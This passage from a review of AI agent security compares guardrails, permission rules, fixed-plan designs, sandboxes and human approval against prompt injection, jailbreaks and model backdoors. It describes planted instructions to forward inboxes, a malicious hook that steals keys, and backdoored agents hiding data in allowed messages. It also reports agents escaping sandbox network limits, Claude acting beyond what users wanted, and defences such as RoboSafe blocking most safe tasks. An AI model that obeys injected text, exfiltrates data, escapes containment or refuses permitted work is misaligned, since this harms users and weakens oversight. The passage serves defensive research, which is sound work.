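RoboSafe, which uses a language model to write safety rules for each situation, prevented the most harm but also stopped the robot from doing most of its useful work. With GPT-4o, it cut harmful outcomes by 88%, but it blocked 91% of safe instructions and reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 64.8% to 11.3%, a drop of 83%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it cut harmful outcomes by 64% and useful work by 66%.

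Llama Guard 3 Vision, a trained classifier, offers a better compromise. It more than halves the harm while blocking fewer than 3% of safe instructions. Harm still occurred in about a fifth of the attacks, which is far too often for a machine that can start a fire. With GPT-4o, the classifier missed 40% of attacks, and only about half of those ended in harm. Even without a guardrail, the robot failed at about a third of the safe tasks, so a more competent robot would probably cause harm in more of the missed attacks.

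The two trained classifiers missed more attacks when given a camera image as well as text. In checks before planning, Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 40.0% to 54.5% and EMBGuard's from 33.1% to 64.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes dilute the warning signs in the instruction. The image also reduced false alarms, so the classifiers may have flagged fewer inputs of every kind. Comparing the text-only and text-plus-image versions at the same false-alarm rate would settle this.

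Checking each action just before the robot performs it gives the check the most information about the situation, but by then the robot may have carried out part of a harmful plan. A check before planning can stop the task sooner. A single classifier can do this in under a second per task, compared with about 23 seconds for RoboSafe.

### Why a 1% success rate can be too high

The formula for repeated prompt injections applies to filters too. If a filter lets through 1% of attacks and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, which an automated attacker can easily make, it is about 95%. To keep the chance below 10% over 100 attempts, the filter can let through only about one attack in 1,000.

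As in the injection tests, real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, the hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, the attacker would have succeeded in about 10% of the scenarios, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. Repeating nearly the same prompt also tends to produce nearly the same result, and a provider may notice the failures and close the account.

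Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker may learn from each failure what the filter blocks, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Once one attempt works, the attacker can often reuse the method or share it. The 63% figure can therefore be too high or too low.

Some harmful projects need many successes in a row, which favours the defender. To illustrate, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. With one attempt per step, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker gets two independent attempts at each step and can recognise a good answer, the chance rises to about 17%.

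## How much protection comes from limiting what an agent can do?

Limiting an agent's actions can work even when the model is completely fooled, whereas a filter has to recognise the attack. If the software around the Lisbon booking agent lets it pay only hotels on an approved list, a planted instruction to pay a stranger fails even if it persuades the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in ordinary software around it.

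*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies security principles from a 1975 paper to agents, including least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. In the paper's travel example, a temporary agent deals with outside services and has only the data needed for one trip. The system deletes this agent afterwards, so any injection it picks up should disappear with it.

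### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, plans the whole task before the agent reads anything from outside. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
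2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

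Suppose the email also contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the order, and the quarantined model cannot carry it out. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which was a weakness of Willison's earlier two-model design. CaMeL addresses this with labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where each value came from and who may read it, so a policy can also stop a private document from reaching the wrong person.

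CaMeL stops nearly all injections in tests, but it also keeps agents from completing many harmless tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. With the paper's own defence, it completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL as maintaining comparable task performance.

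The policies probably explain much of this disagreement. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on. With them off, it completed roughly twice as many, about the same as the paper's own agent. Without the policies, CaMeL still prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, but it no longer protects against a false address.

Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If a user asks the agent to deal with the requests in this morning's email, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Agents that operate a screen have a similar problem, because the planner can't predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for events such as cookie notices. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the agent kept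 up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A fake cookie notice could still send the agent to an attacker's website, because clicking on cookie notices was part of the plan.

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when several work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that an injection read by one CaMeL agent could influence the plan of another.

### Progent's and AgentSpec's rules

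CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checker between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the settings allowed for it, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the rules have to expand to allow reading emails and posting to the user's Slack account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so the checker blocks the call.

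A language model writes and updates the rules, and an injection could fool that model too. A separate logic program therefore compares every update with the existing rules:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Here A(P) is the set of tool calls the current rules allow, and A(P′) is the set the new rules would allow. If the condition holds, the update adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of updates did.

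With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion automatically, so the low rates came from the quality of the model's rules, not the logic check. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules about events. For example, a rule can require the agent to ask the user before any bank transfer to someone who is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the model reconsider.

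In tests where the researchers had written rules for the kinds of task involved, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of household-robot tasks, with delays of only milliseconds. But in the household-robot tests with jailbreaks described earlier, it cut harmful outcomes by only about a quarter with GPT-4o. Rules only cover hazards that their author anticipated. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught about 71% of the robot hazards.

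Writing good rules is hard for people too. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app's developer knows what the app is for, while an agent gets a different task every time. Small oversights can also leave gaps. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a check on tool calls looked for a field named "recipient", but the field in the email tool it was meant to guard was named "recipients". A cruder approach, removing tools the task didn't seem to need, stopped every attack in the same study but cut task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%.

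### AttriGuard's second run

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that needs no list of permitted actions. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent's latest step with a version of the outside content that keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as an instruction. If the user's request caused the call, the agent should make much the same call again. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the outside text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks it. In the Lisbon example, AttriGuard should allow the agent to look up a hotel's price but block it from emailing a passport scan to a stranger.

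The second run starts from the same history as the first, so earlier differences in planning don't look like signs of an attack. AttriGuard also compares calls by meaning, because a model may word the same message differently each time.

No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four models and two benchmarks. With AttriGuard, agents completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks and used twice as many tokens, while CaMeL used about five times as many. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could try repeatedly succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. This is a good result, but AttriGuard offers no guarantee, unlike CaMeL's fixed plan.

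He and colleagues exclude cases where the user asks the agent to take instructions from outside text. For example, if a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, the agent would be following the user's request by doing whatever the attacker wrote.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment and controls what gets in and out. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes several commercial versions. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, announced in March 2026, restricts which websites an OpenClaw agent can contact and which files it can change. These restrictions apply to scripts the agent writes as well as to its official tools.

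Isolation alone can't block a harmful action without also blocking legitimate ones that use the same permissions. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of a set-up guide with instructions for a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects need such programs, but this one steals a secret key.

Kairos delays the decision by letting the agent continue on a temporary copy of the files. When the new program tries to send the key out, Kairos blocks the attempt and discards the program. Fixed rules settle most actions, and a person or a separate model decides the rest.

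The table shows their results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Users' tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Kairos has the best balance, but its designers ran these tests themselves, and ran each set-up only once. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the tests measured how well Kairos makes decisions, not whether its sandbox works. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which probably made the stricter defences look less useful than they would be in practice. Progent did much worse here than in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and set-up.

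Attackers who could adapt their injections over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that still worked against Kairos involved tasks where the user had delegated authority to a document, a case that He and colleagues exclude.

Agents are harder to protect on open-ended tasks without making them less useful. On tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), where the agent discovers what it needs to do along the way, an undefended agent completed 55.5% of users' tasks during attacks. It completed 37.1% with Kairos and 5.8% with Progent.

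### Human approval and fatigue

Asking the user before every risky action would stop many attacks if users always paid attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they look more closely at a few important questions than at many small ones.

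Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's figures support a hypothesis of the same decline in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of developers.

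The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, the rate is low enough to show that ordinary approval prompts are a weak defence.

Approval prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves a set-up script also approves whatever code is inside it.

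### What deployed agents use

Commercial coding agents increasingly use a model to determine when to ask the user for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit the current project freely, while a classifier checks riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it read, so neither can directly influence the classifier's decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

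In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did about as well in an earlier test, catching 83% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried each of 72 injection scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so there were very few attacks for auto mode to prevent. Automatic review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had developed these injections against an older Claude model, so the results are weak evidence of how the current models would fare against an attacker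 who adapts to them.

Users often remove the limits themselves. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because people may be tired or in a hurry when they approve.

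### Which attacks these limits contain

The table covers only harmful actions. Most of its entries are inferred from how each limit works, because the Progent and AttriGuard papers assume an unmodified model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a backdoor because it inserts the malicious tool call directly, so the result doesn't depend on fooling the model.

| Limit | Injection in outside text | Jailbreak by the user | Backdoor in the model |
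|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Stops new steps; policies needed for false data | No | Partly |
| Progent | Stops calls outside the rules | Only if an organisation sets fixed rules | Stops calls outside the rules |
| AgentSpec | If a rule covers the action | If the user can't waive the rule | If a rule covers the action |
| AttriGuard | Usually | No | Probably not |
| Sandbox | Stops forbidden effects outside it | If the user doesn't control it | Stops forbidden effects outside it |
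| Human approval | If the user notices | No | If the user notices |

CaMeL's protection against a backdoor depends on where the trigger is. A trigger on a web page would never reach the privileged model, but one in the user's request could make that model write a malicious plan, which only the policies could then stop. The policies might fail too. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL treats values written directly into the plan as trusted, so a backdoored model could write in the attacker's address and have it trusted.

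If a harmless word triggers the backdoor, the word would probably still be there in AttriGuard's second run, so the agent would make the same bad call again.

Backdoors in memory behave much like injections if the system records where each entry came from. Kairos does this for files, so anything the agent writes after reading untrusted text stays untrusted in later sessions.

These limits do little against model interrogation, because it mainly produces text and the person using it usually runs the agent and can remove the limits. They also do little against any jailbreak meant to produce harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon. A malicious user who legitimately holds the permissions for an action can approve it themselves.

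Harm done through allowed actions is the hardest to prevent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker from making an agent favour one product among several valid options. If text on the Lisbon hotel's page leads the agent to book that hotel within the user's budget, every tool call is permitted. A backdoored agent could also hide private data inside a message to an approved recipient. Kairos would catch the data if it were unaltered, but Hempel and colleagues assume the agent doesn't disguise it.

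### Guarantees or robust models?

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on these limits rather than on the model itself. Willison wants guarantees rather than training or filters that stop most attacks, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade." Christodorescu and colleagues think a provable defence may be impossible to build on a component as unpredictable as a language model.

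*SecPO* (2026) partly disagrees. It reports that training a model on simulated attacks also protected it against stronger attacks it had not seen, without making it less useful. It argues that this result weakens the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, and notes that sandboxes have failed too. It still recommends using robust models, detectors and sandboxes together.

Sandboxes do fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which defends system-level limits, describes a case in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software and got around network restrictions. Some of the model-level safeguards were off at the time. System-level limits can guarantee containment only if the designers have blocked every way out, and more capable agents will be better at finding the ones the designers missed.

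There are equally strong arguments against relying only on the model, which an attacker may have backdoored, and against relying only on limits, since an agent can do harm through the actions they allow. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes relying mainly on system design and requiring the model to resist manipulation only on narrow tasks, such as extracting an address from an email.

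Shi and colleagues' results support combining a robust model with limits on what the agent can do. Claude Sonnet 4 was already fairly robust on AgentDojo, where 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Adding Progent cut that to 0.5%.
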